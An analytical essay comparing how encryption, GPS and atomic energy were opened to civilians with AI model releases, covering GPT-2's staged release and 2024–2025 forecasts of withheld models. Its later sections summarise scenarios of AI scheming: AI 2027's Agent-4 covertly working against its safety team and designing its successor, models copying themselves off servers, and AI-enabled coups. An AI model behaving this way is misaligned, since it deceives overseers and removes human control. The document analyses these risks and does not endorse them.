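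Once the mathematics was public, the dispute shifted to products. The United States classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. Americans could legally use keys of any length at home, so companies such as Netscape, an early web browser maker, sold a strong version there and a weak one abroad. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message from the weak version in eight days, mostly on idle workstations. The limit was meant to keep exported encryption weak enough for intelligence agencies to break, and they could presumably do so much faster than Doligez.

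Officials also tried to offer strong encryption without losing the ability to listen. The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, would encrypt telephone calls with a method designed by the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and give the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the eavesdropping feature and still use the strong encryption. Hardly anyone outside government wanted the chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years. Similarly, in Britain before the 1997 election, GCHQ was pressing ministers to outlaw public-key encryption unless the agency held everyone's private keys, according to the newsletter Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*.

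The courts made the American limits harder to defend. Schneier had published a textbook with encryption code printed in the back. The State Department allowed export of the book but not of a floppy disk containing the same code, and the engineer Phil Karn sued. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In Bernstein's case, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before it could. No final judgment struck down the controls, but the government had faced a real chance of losing.

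By then the limits protected very little. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. Foreign companies sold strong encryption to customers whom American firms had to turn away, and online shops needed it to take credit cards. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products of any key length after a one-time technical review. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned, and some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. The agencies also kept whatever private knowledge they had of how to break or get round encryption, but this was a much weaker advantage than a guarantee that foreigners would use short keys.

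### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver that picks up at least four of them can work out where it is. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House (1983) announced that it was prepared to make GPS available to civilian aircraft once the system was working. A popular story holds that President Reagan opened the system to civilians after the shootdown.

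Civilian use of GPS was planned from the beginning. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the 1973 memo in which the Pentagon set up the programme and asked its designers to consider civilian needs, and a 1974 plan for an unencrypted signal open to both military and civilian users. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, adds that the Pentagon announced a civilian access policy in 1981. He found no directive from 1983 that changed anything, but he argues that Reagan's statement gave civilian use political backing, and officials cited it for years in arguments with the military.

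The Pentagon withheld GPS's full accuracy from civilians. The system's designers had expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the encrypted military one to about 10, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). The civilian signal turned out to be much more accurate than that, so the Pentagon deliberately degraded it. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites broadcast slightly wrong clock signals and orbital data. The errors followed a code, and only authorised receivers could remove them. The government's briefing *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* puts the error at about 100 metres 95% of the time. The errors shifted in a way that stopped users from quickly averaging them out.

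The Pentagon deliberately caused most of the error in civilian satellite navigation by degrading the signal, a practice called Selective Availability. The National Research Council found that this typically contributed 24 metres of error to a receiver's measured distance to a satellite. The upper atmosphere contributed 7 metres, errors in the satellites' clocks and orbital data 3.6, and three smaller sources less than 2 metres each. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 25 metres with Selective Availability and 8 without it.

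The United States began deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals in March 1990, then stopped that September as it prepared for war against Iraq. American forces had too few military receivers and had bought civilian ones, so a restriction meant to help them was making their own navigation less accurate. The United States resumed the degradation in July 1991.

Civilians soon found a way round the error that the military deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. A station at a precisely known location can compare that location with its GPS position, work out the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. This technique, differential GPS, reduced the error to between 1 and 7 metres. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, and the Department of Transportation began a satellite system that would do the same for aircraft. Weeden notes that one federal department was now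 paying to correct an error that another was paying to introduce.

Foreign rivals added to the pressure. In *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) warned that the United States would lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of GPS if it managed the system unreliably. The Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported that users in Japan and Europe were growing reluctant to adopt GPS as their standard and were considering alternatives. Russia already had its own system, Glonass. RAND also advised the armed forces to prepare for other countries to gain precise positioning instead of counting on being able to deny it to them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*.

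In the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), President Clinton announced that the degradation of civilian GPS signals would end within a decade and that the armed forces would have time to prepare. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was to find other ways to deny GPS to an enemy without unduly disrupting civilian use. From 2000, the President would decide each year whether to continue the degradation.

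The first annual review ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal. A declassified memo from April 2000, released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), gives the reasons Clinton's security and science advisers presented to him privately. Defense Secretary William Cohen had concluded that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility" and that the economic and international benefits of a better civilian signal far outweighed it. The Pentagon could now block GPS over a single region if necessary. The advisers also hoped that a quick decision would discourage Europe from building Galileo, its own satellite system. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), which explained the change to the public, mentioned regional blocking, safety, science and commerce, but not Galileo.

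By then more than 4 million people were using GPS, and the White House expected the $8 billion market to double in three years (*Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*, 2000). The government stopped degrading the civilian signal just after midnight on May 2, Washington time. The official *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that the error would fall from within 100 metres to within 20. In the first few hours one receiver recorded an error of only 2.8 metres, according to a plot by Rob Conley for the Air Force's GPS Support Center in *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. GPS performed better than the U.S. Department of Defense (2001) promised when it committed itself to 36 metres, compared with 100 in the 1995 standard.

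Clinton's order left the degradation feature on the satellites and told the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent its reactivation. The government did not decide until 2007 to buy the next generation of satellites without it, according to *Selective Availability* on the official GPS website. Until then, civilian users relied on the government's promise not to degrade their signal again.

The military kept its own encrypted signals. It later developed a new one, M-code, that would let it jam civilian signals in an area without affecting its own receivers. Weeden thinks this gave the military little reason to make the civilian signal hard to jam, since it might want to jam it. Civilian signals still have little protection against interference, and American export controls restrict the sale of receivers built to resist it. A 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association of people who work in flight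 operations, found that false GPS signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly near war zones.

Europe built Galileo because it wanted a satellite navigation system that the US military did not control, and American attempts to dissuade it only strengthened support for the project. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, and a modern smartphone uses both GPS and Galileo, along with Russian and Chinese satellites. Generous access to GPS was not enough to make Europe accept depending on a system that another government could switch off. Allied governments that rely on American AI models today have the same worry.

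### How well one explanation fits all three

Rivals or outsiders had obtained much of the technology before each opening, as the explanation holds, but their access is a poor predictor of when a state will open a technology. Congress took five years to respond to the Soviet bomb, and the United States restricted encryption exports for more than two decades after Diffie and Hellman had published. A state can keep a restriction long after the secret is out if it still hinders people the state wants to hinder. The 40-bit limit could not stop a determined foreign government from writing its own strong encryption, but it left many ordinary foreigners using software whose encryption American agencies could break.

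The explanation also leaves out competition for users. States compete with rivals for users as well as for military strength, and competing for users pushes a state towards release. In 1954 US officials wanted American companies to build reactors before the Soviet Union could offer them to other countries, and in 2000 they wanted the world to keep using GPS.

Civilian value had clearly grown for GPS, which had millions of users and a multibillion-dollar market when the government stopped degrading the civilian signal, and for encryption, which online commerce needed. It had hardly grown for atomic energy. Nobody had a profitable reactor in 1954, and the government had to pay companies to try building one. The explanation would fit atomic energy if national prestige counted as civilian value, but then it would also fit almost any technology a government wanted to show off.

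How hard a state resists opening a technology to civilians seems to depend mostly on whether it can keep a separate military advantage. The evidence is best for GPS, where the declassified memo shows that the Pentagon endorsed the change when it could block the signal regionally. Civilian and military uses of atomic energy could also be separated fairly well, because power reactors are distinct from bombs and the government still owned the fuel and kept weapons to itself. The uses of encryption can't be separated this way, because a method that hides a bank transfer from a thief also hides a message from an intelligence agency. Officials therefore had no safe version to release, and they tried to create one with the Clipper chip. When it failed, they kept the export limits for several more years and gave way only when technology, business and the courts were all against them.

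Nuclear weapons test the explanation against a technology that stayed closed. Nine countries have them, so rivals possess the technology, yet no state has opened weapon design to its citizens. A bomb has almost no civilian use, and a state could not publish the design and keep its advantage. This fits the explanation, but it is not reassuring for anyone who expects a decisive AI system to follow the path of GPS, because states kept the part that could win a war closed even when they opened civilian atomic energy.

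All three cases were chosen because the technology reached civilians, and they are mostly American. With three conditions and only three cases, it is easy to fit an explanation to the outcome afterwards. I would put more weight on documents that show what officials thought at the time, such as the memo of April 2000, than on the pattern across the cases.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

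The most obvious difference between these technologies and AI is who builds them. The US government owned the bomb plants and the satellites, and GCHQ employed Ellis, Cocks and Williamson, so these technologies started out closed and officials had to decide to open them. Private companies build the leading AI models, sell them from the start and need the revenue. A government that wants to close one has to take it away from paying customers, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. Encryption after 1976 is the nearest precedent, since companies and academics were building it and the state was trying to hold it back. The legal arguments may not apply to AI, however. Courts treated source code as speech partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a model's weights that way.

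An AI model also combines uses that the older technologies kept apart. GPS had two signals, and the Atomic Energy Commission could lend a hospital a radioactive sample too small for a weapon. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them for a bank that wants to repair them and for an army that wants to exploit them. Developers can separate the two uses only with safeguards, which users may learn to get round, as sailors got round Selective Availability with differential GPS. But differential GPS only removed an error of known size, whereas a user who defeats the safeguards on a decisive system could get the whole military capability.

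It was also easy to offer the GPS signal to the world free of charge, because the satellites broadcast regardless of how many people listen, and another receiver costs the Pentagon nothing. An AI model, by contrast, needs scarce chips for every answer, so a state or company that no longer cared about secrecy could still keep the model from most civilians.

The timescales are also very different. American officials took eight years to reopen commercial atomic energy and gave themselves ten to phase out Selective Availability. If open AI models stay only months behind closed ones, most restrictions will be obsolete before a government has finished reviewing them. A growing gap would be more worrying. The Soviet Union could catch up on the bomb, and Europe on satellite navigation, by steady work, because neither technology helped its owner design the next version. If an AI system sharply speeds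 up research on its own successor, a rival working at the old pace would fall further behind each month, and the pressure that opened the earlier technologies might never build.

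## GPT-2: the first language model withheld over misuse

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a small laboratory, described its language model GPT-2 but declined to publish it. AI researchers usually shared their trained models, so the refusal made headlines. GPT-2 was the first prominent language model that its developer withheld for fear of misuse. Unlike atomic energy and GPS, which governments first controlled, GPT-2 belonged to a private company, which made the decision alone.

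GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that a good sample usually took a few tries, that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. The company still feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It withheld the full model, training data and training code, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version.

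### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It did not promise to release the model later, only to discuss the decision again in six months. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) dates the change of policy to May, when OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for harm in between. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the whole nine months as a staged release, which makes the process look more planned than it was.

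| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report, a template for sharing agreements |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector |

OpenAI could stop at any stage, but with the weights online it could not go back to an earlier one.

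Four university groups got access to the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public did. Some received the model, and others requested text through an interface without holding the weights. The groups could not use GPT-2 commercially or pass it on. They had to report on their research every four weeks and show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, points out that testers in such arrangements may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose the early users.

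### What the partners tested

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how believable GPT-2's news stories were. In their first experiments, a person picked the best samples, and 72% of readers in one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. They then had a program generate 300 stories with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, without human selection, and 200 people per version rated a story for believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some readers noticed errors and explained them away, and none said they thought a machine had written the story. Every story began from the same sentence about the seizure of a North Korean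 ship, so the scores may not hold for other subjects.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The copies produced propaganda that was mostly consistent with each ideology. The extra training also made the text much harder to detect with Grover, a rival model that could recognise machine-written news. Grover still almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

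OpenAI also worked on detecting GPT-2's output. Its simple detector identified text from the smallest version with 88% accuracy and text from the full model with only 74%, where guessing would give 50%. By November it had a detector that reached about 95% on the full model. If a website received a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

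The company also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its own warning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forum monitoring reveals little about states and sophisticated criminal groups, which had the most resources to misuse the model and were hardest to observe.

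### Two students publish a copy

OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that 80 graphics processors could train it in a month. OpenAI's previous model had needed 8 processors for a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger. Renting the 80 processors would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

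Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had built a copy of GPT-2 by early June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he says he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and Google provided most of the computing power for free. He planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private. His *Addendum* explains that even an imperfect copy might save someone else much of the work of building a better one.

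Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, chose to publish. They released their own full-size version on August 22, two days after OpenAI released the half-size model. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had also provided free. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's published code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. On most standard datasets, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that, judging by the figures, it seemed slightly less powerful than GPT-2, but that nobody had had time to test it properly.

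The case for waiting depended on how much time it would provide, and this release removed most of that time. OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published the full model. Such restraint fails if even one group publishes. If six groups each have an independent four-in-five chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is about one in four. The delay was also short for its purpose. Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, later wrote that research on the social effects of a release can take months and sometimes years.

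The students justified publishing by citing OpenAI's finding that the half-size model was roughly as good as the full one at writing fake news. They reasoned that a full-size copy would therefore add little danger. They also argued that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, points out that a skilled bad actor with enough computing power could also have replicated the model.

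OpenAI waited almost eleven more weeks, until November, to publish the full model. It said that the model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also hoped the release would help researchers detect GPT-2's text. Others had released larger models since August, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan mainly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last weeks of withholding therefore did little to protect the public.

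The credibility argument has a flaw that matters for later models. OpenAI compared the full model with the one it had released in August. By that test, a developer could justify releasing even a very dangerous model, as long as each release was only slightly riskier than the last. A comparison with February's small model would have shown the total increase in risk, but the Cornell survey did not include that model.

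### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how "unremarkable" the technology was, according to IEEE Spectrum. OpenAI's representatives replied that they were concerned about text generators in general, The Next Web reported. That reply does not fit the February announcement very well, since OpenAI gave malicious use as its reason for withholding this particular model. The attention benefited OpenAI, but that does not show that its worries were insincere.

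Others objected that withholding the model harmed open research and restricted the wrong people. Howard noted that an organisation without $100,000 to spend could not study the full model, but a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily build one. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's partnerships solved this problem only for the four groups it had chosen. Howard was still undecided, because publishing the model without warning would have given nobody time to prepare.

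Critics also doubted the threat, since people already write more persuasive falsehoods than GPT-2 could. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the danger lay in volume. Someone could cheaply fake mass support for a cause with thousands of short, varied comments, even if none were brilliant. He expected a copy to appear within months but still defended withholding the model, partly because he wanted the field to practise on a low-stakes case.

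OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, gave a similar defence. He said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and had to create them if none existed. This is a better argument than the one about fake news, because it does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. But a false alarm can make the next warning less credible. Clark later became more cautious about acting on predictions. In a look back at GPT-2 that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes, he called justifying present policy with imagined future risks a big problem.

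### GPT-3 and the sale of access

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, differently. It described the model in May 2020 and in June began offering it through a programming interface, at first only to applicants it approved, without publishing the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI soon charged customers by the amount of text the model processed. When it announced the interface, it said that sales would help pay for research, that few organisations could run so large a model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the weights.

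Selling access this way let OpenAI allow wide use while keeping control, because every request had to pass through its machines. OpenAI had to judge the risk of each version of GPT-2 before releasing it and could not correct a mistake afterward. With GPT-3 it could admit some users, see what they did, limit how much text they generated, close abusive accounts and then admit more users. It now staged access by the number of users instead of the size of the model. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list in the countries it served.

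Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that someone would eventually build a public interface for producing synthetic text at scale. They called this a substantial threat because easy tools let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI was now selling a similar interface. Its safety depended on whether the company noticed misuse among a growing number of requests and was willing to turn away paying customers.

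Keeping GPT-3's weights private did not stop imitation either. In July 2020 Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that aimed to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. But the greater cost of training slowed imitators, and BLOOM, a downloadable model of about the same size, did not appear until July 2022. This gave OpenAI a lead of roughly two years, compared with six months for GPT-2.

The change also made OpenAI's motives harder to judge. OpenAI sold nothing based on GPT-2 and charged its research partners no fee, so withholding the model cost it little revenue. Keeping GPT-3's weights private, by contrast, could limit misuse, protect sales and make copying harder. In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft, which had invested $1bn the year before, an exclusive licence to the underlying model, and with it deeper access than ordinary customers had.

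### How far the case carries over

GPT-2 was far from a decisive capability. The main fear was that it could make propaganda cheaper, and OpenAI could not have used it to win a war, break into a network or automate its own research. The episode shows that a developer may accept criticism to reduce misuse, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the same developer would share a model that gave it a large advantage.

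Several governments experimented with GPT-2, and OpenAI discussed it in Congress, but no government challenged the company's control by ordering it to publish or withhold the model. A government would have had little reason to intervene when two students could reproduce the model in a few months.

The speed at which others copied GPT-2 is a better guide to a decisive capability, as long as open models stay only months behind closed ones. A public copy appeared after six months, slightly longer than the lag Mozilla estimated for open models in September 2026.

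Three of the seven people who wrote the February 2019 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the next prominent model withheld over concerns about misuse.

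## Forecasts of 2024 and 2025 that the best models would stay inside

Before companies began restricting models again in 2026, several writers predicted that the strongest systems would leave the market, but they disagreed about who would withhold them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to take charge. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research expected companies to keep their best models for their own research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, combined the two ideas. All of them had little evidence, and events up to the end of 2026 support only parts of their predictions.

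### A government project first, civilians later

*The Project*, an essay in Aschenbrenner's June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the most advanced American AI work will be some form of government project. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers, so the prediction does not necessarily mean nationalisation.

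His argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thought a lead of a few months in it might decide a war, and that no government would let a start-up control it. A private company probably couldn't protect its models' weights from Chinese intelligence. Competing companies would also struggle to slow down for safety, since each would have to trust the others to do the same. And a chief executive with sole command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

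Aschenbrenner expected officials to react late and then very fast, as they did to Covid in March 2020. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs.

Aschenbrenner expected civilians to get access once the initial danger had passed and the world was stable again. The government would keep the military uses permanently, and companies would develop the rest, as Boeing went from bombers to the 707 airliner. He gave no date for this, but he expected superintelligence by 2030, so the wait would probably run into the 2030s. In the meantime, people might have open models a couple of years behind the best ones. He also wanted to offer other countries the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, as in Atoms for Peace.

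This forecast is weakest on the end of the emergency. The government would decide when the danger had passed, and saying so would end its exclusive advantage. Boeing could also sell an airliner without giving the buyer a bomber, but a general AI model is much harder to split into military and civilian products.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Armies depend on all of these, yet the state buys them from private firms and is often not even the largest customer. Nationalising them would be expensive, and states have kept their secrets and their technological lead without it. The comparison fits present AI quite well, but it is less convincing for a system that could win a war within months, because buying steel never gave anyone that ability. The disagreement is mostly about whether advanced AI will be more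 like the atomic bomb or more like steel, and neither comparison can settle it.

A different complaint is that Aschenbrenner's framing is harmful. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on research into how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. People who see a threat to the nation turn to military force and deterrence, while those who see a threat to humanity are more open to cooperation and mutual restraint. Officials who accept the national framing could then help bring about the race that Aschenbrenner predicted.

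The government may already have the legal means for a takeover. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the President control the distribution of essential supplies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use these powers to claim the computing power needed to train leading models. That would in effect ban training them anywhere else, and the government would not have to own any AI company.

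### Research that feeds on itself

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion without assuming a government takeover. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company, so the best use of a very capable model may be to do their work. A company with such a model builds its successor sooner, and the successor speeds up research again. As the company's lead grows, it has less reason to sell rivals the model behind that lead. Stix and colleagues expected companies to reduce outside access, and thought some models might stay internal for as long as they were in use.

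These forecasts rested on thin evidence. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, but that shows only that it used AI internally, not that it kept its best models from customers. AI Frontiers gave a better example in August 2025: OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the leading mathematics competition and would not release it for months. Even this is ambiguous, because companies normally spend months testing a model before they sell it.

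Stix and colleagues worried in particular that a company might use a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer never intended, for AI research. The model could then gather resources and influence its successors unnoticed. They also worried that rapid, hidden progress could give the company so much power so quickly that democratic institutions would have no time to respond.

They proposed that companies do the following:

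- test models for scheming before internal use, and not only before sale
- set rules for which employees may use a model and for what
- appoint a team to monitor internal use and a board to oversee the decisions
- tell selected government agencies what the internal models can do and how the company has tested them
- prepare emergency plans together with governments

They also reviewed more than 20 laws and bills in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Regulators might therefore already have some authority over internal use.

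The first three proposals rely on a company to supervise itself when, according to Apollo's forecast, it has the most to gain from secrecy. The fourth seems the most useful because it gives someone outside the company a chance to object. Stix and colleagues suggested that companies might accept it in return for energy and better security, which only a government can easily offer.

### *AI 2027*, model by model

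Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned the feedback loop into a detailed story in *AI 2027* and tested it in about 25 tabletop exercises. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The scenario tracks how much each model speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms, which accounts for about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power.

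| Model | Appears | Speed of algorithm research | Access outside OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 times normal, later 2 | On sale from early 2026, with a cheaper mini version in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Briefings for US officials, no release |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | Weaker mini version on sale in July, limited access for close allies in August |
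| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | None |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | No figure | Senior officials in December, the public by mid-2028 |

In "AI 2027", OpenBrain at first uses Agent-1 for research and sells an older model. It releases Agent-1 when several competing models, one of them with open weights, catch up with the older one. China is about six months behind and has little effect on this decision. But if Chinese spies stole Agent-1's weights, China could do research almost 50% faster, so OpenBrain starts to improve its security.

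In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-2 is the first model that OpenBrain withholds from the public. Its safety team finds that the model might be able to break into servers and copy itself. The company cites such dangers as its reason for withholding the model, but its real motive is to concentrate on research. A side note adds that further training is still improving the model quickly and that a delay of a few months before release is normal. About 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do.

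In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The President rejects nationalisation on the advice of technology executives, but the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The company's employees soon need security clearances, and secrecy now serves the government as well as the company.

Even allies learn nothing about Agent-3 at first. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment. Stix and colleagues hoped that a broader reading of "deployment" would close this loophole.

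In July, OpenBrain's American competitors release models nearly as good as those OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much to use, but is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. An outside evaluator trains Agent-3-mini further on biological weapons data and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs in making such weapons. OpenBrain can sell the model because its safeguards are hard to get round and its weights stay on the company's servers. The next month, the White House gives its Five Eyes allies limited access to Agent-3 itself, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China.

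In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers have signs by September that Agent-4 is working against them, and they ask the company to stop using it. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. In the version where the race continues, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then secretly designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests. The public receives Agent-5 in mid-2028, after humans have probably lost control of it.

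Competition from American companies and competition from China therefore have opposite effects in this story. OpenBrain releases Agent-1, its mini version and later Agent-3-mini when competitors' products are catching up. The race with China produces security clearances, a refusal to pause and a plan to seize the data centres of lagging American companies, but never a release for civilians. The seizure would have removed the competition that prompted OpenBrain's releases.

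*AI 2027* describes one imagined path and says that its guesses beyond 2026 are much less well grounded than the earlier ones. Its authors forecast 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, and in July 2025 they moved the median for full coding automation another year and a half later. The order of events in the scenario therefore matters more than the dates.

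### Sabotage as a limit on monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected both a hands-off approach to AI and an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that if one state came close to dominating through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

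If they are right, a state cannot count on keeping a decisive system to itself, because an exclusive project is the kind most likely to provoke an attack. But this threat does little directly to give civilians access, because rivals want to avoid being dominated and would not care whether ordinary Americans could use the model.

To judge civilian access, Hendrycks and colleagues compare how much a capability helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Wide release makes sense if defenders gain more, but otherwise states should keep the capability away from terrorists and criminals. If a model can design a dangerous virus, an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine and get it to millions of people. Software is less one-sided, because a company that finds a flaw in its own product can often fix it the same week.

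The result would be general access to most AI, with safeguards or vetting for a few dangerous abilities. This would give civilians much more access than Aschenbrenner's plan, and it resembles what developers tried in 2026. The test is hard to apply when one model does both kinds of work and nobody knows the balance until people have used it. The test also doesn't settle what to do with AI that automates AI research, which is neither a weapon nor a defence but might decide the race, so deterrence has to cover that case.

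### Ruling without anyone's help

The most serious objection to keeping a decisive system inside is that doing so could make a few people too powerful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought.

Anyone who wants to seize a country illegally has so far needed help from many people, including soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the power on. Each of them can refuse, leak the plan or join the other side. This check works even when courts and parliaments have failed, and it has stopped coups that seemed likely to succeed.

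AI could remove the check by doing these people's jobs. If a system can plan operations, break into networks, write propaganda and eventually control weapons, its controller needs far fewer human collaborators. Copies of a model do not refuse to work or leak plans to journalists unless someone builds them to. The danger is greatest if only the group has access. Comparable systems would let its opponents detect the plot, defend their networks and organise resistance at the same speed. Otherwise they would be working at human speed, perhaps without knowing what the group's AI can do.

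Exclusive access is one of three dangers in the Forethought report, along with AI systems that openly obey one leader and systems whose builders have given them a secret loyalty. Keeping a model internal makes the last two dangers worse, because few outsiders can examine it.

Aschenbrenner saw part of this problem when he noted that a chief executive might not need even his own employees for a coup, since AI would have replaced most of them. He proposed giving control to the government, whose checks have held for centuries, including generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders. But a general's refusal matters only while the government needs the general. Moving an exclusive system from a company to the White House changes who could misuse it but doesn't restore the need for other people's cooperation.

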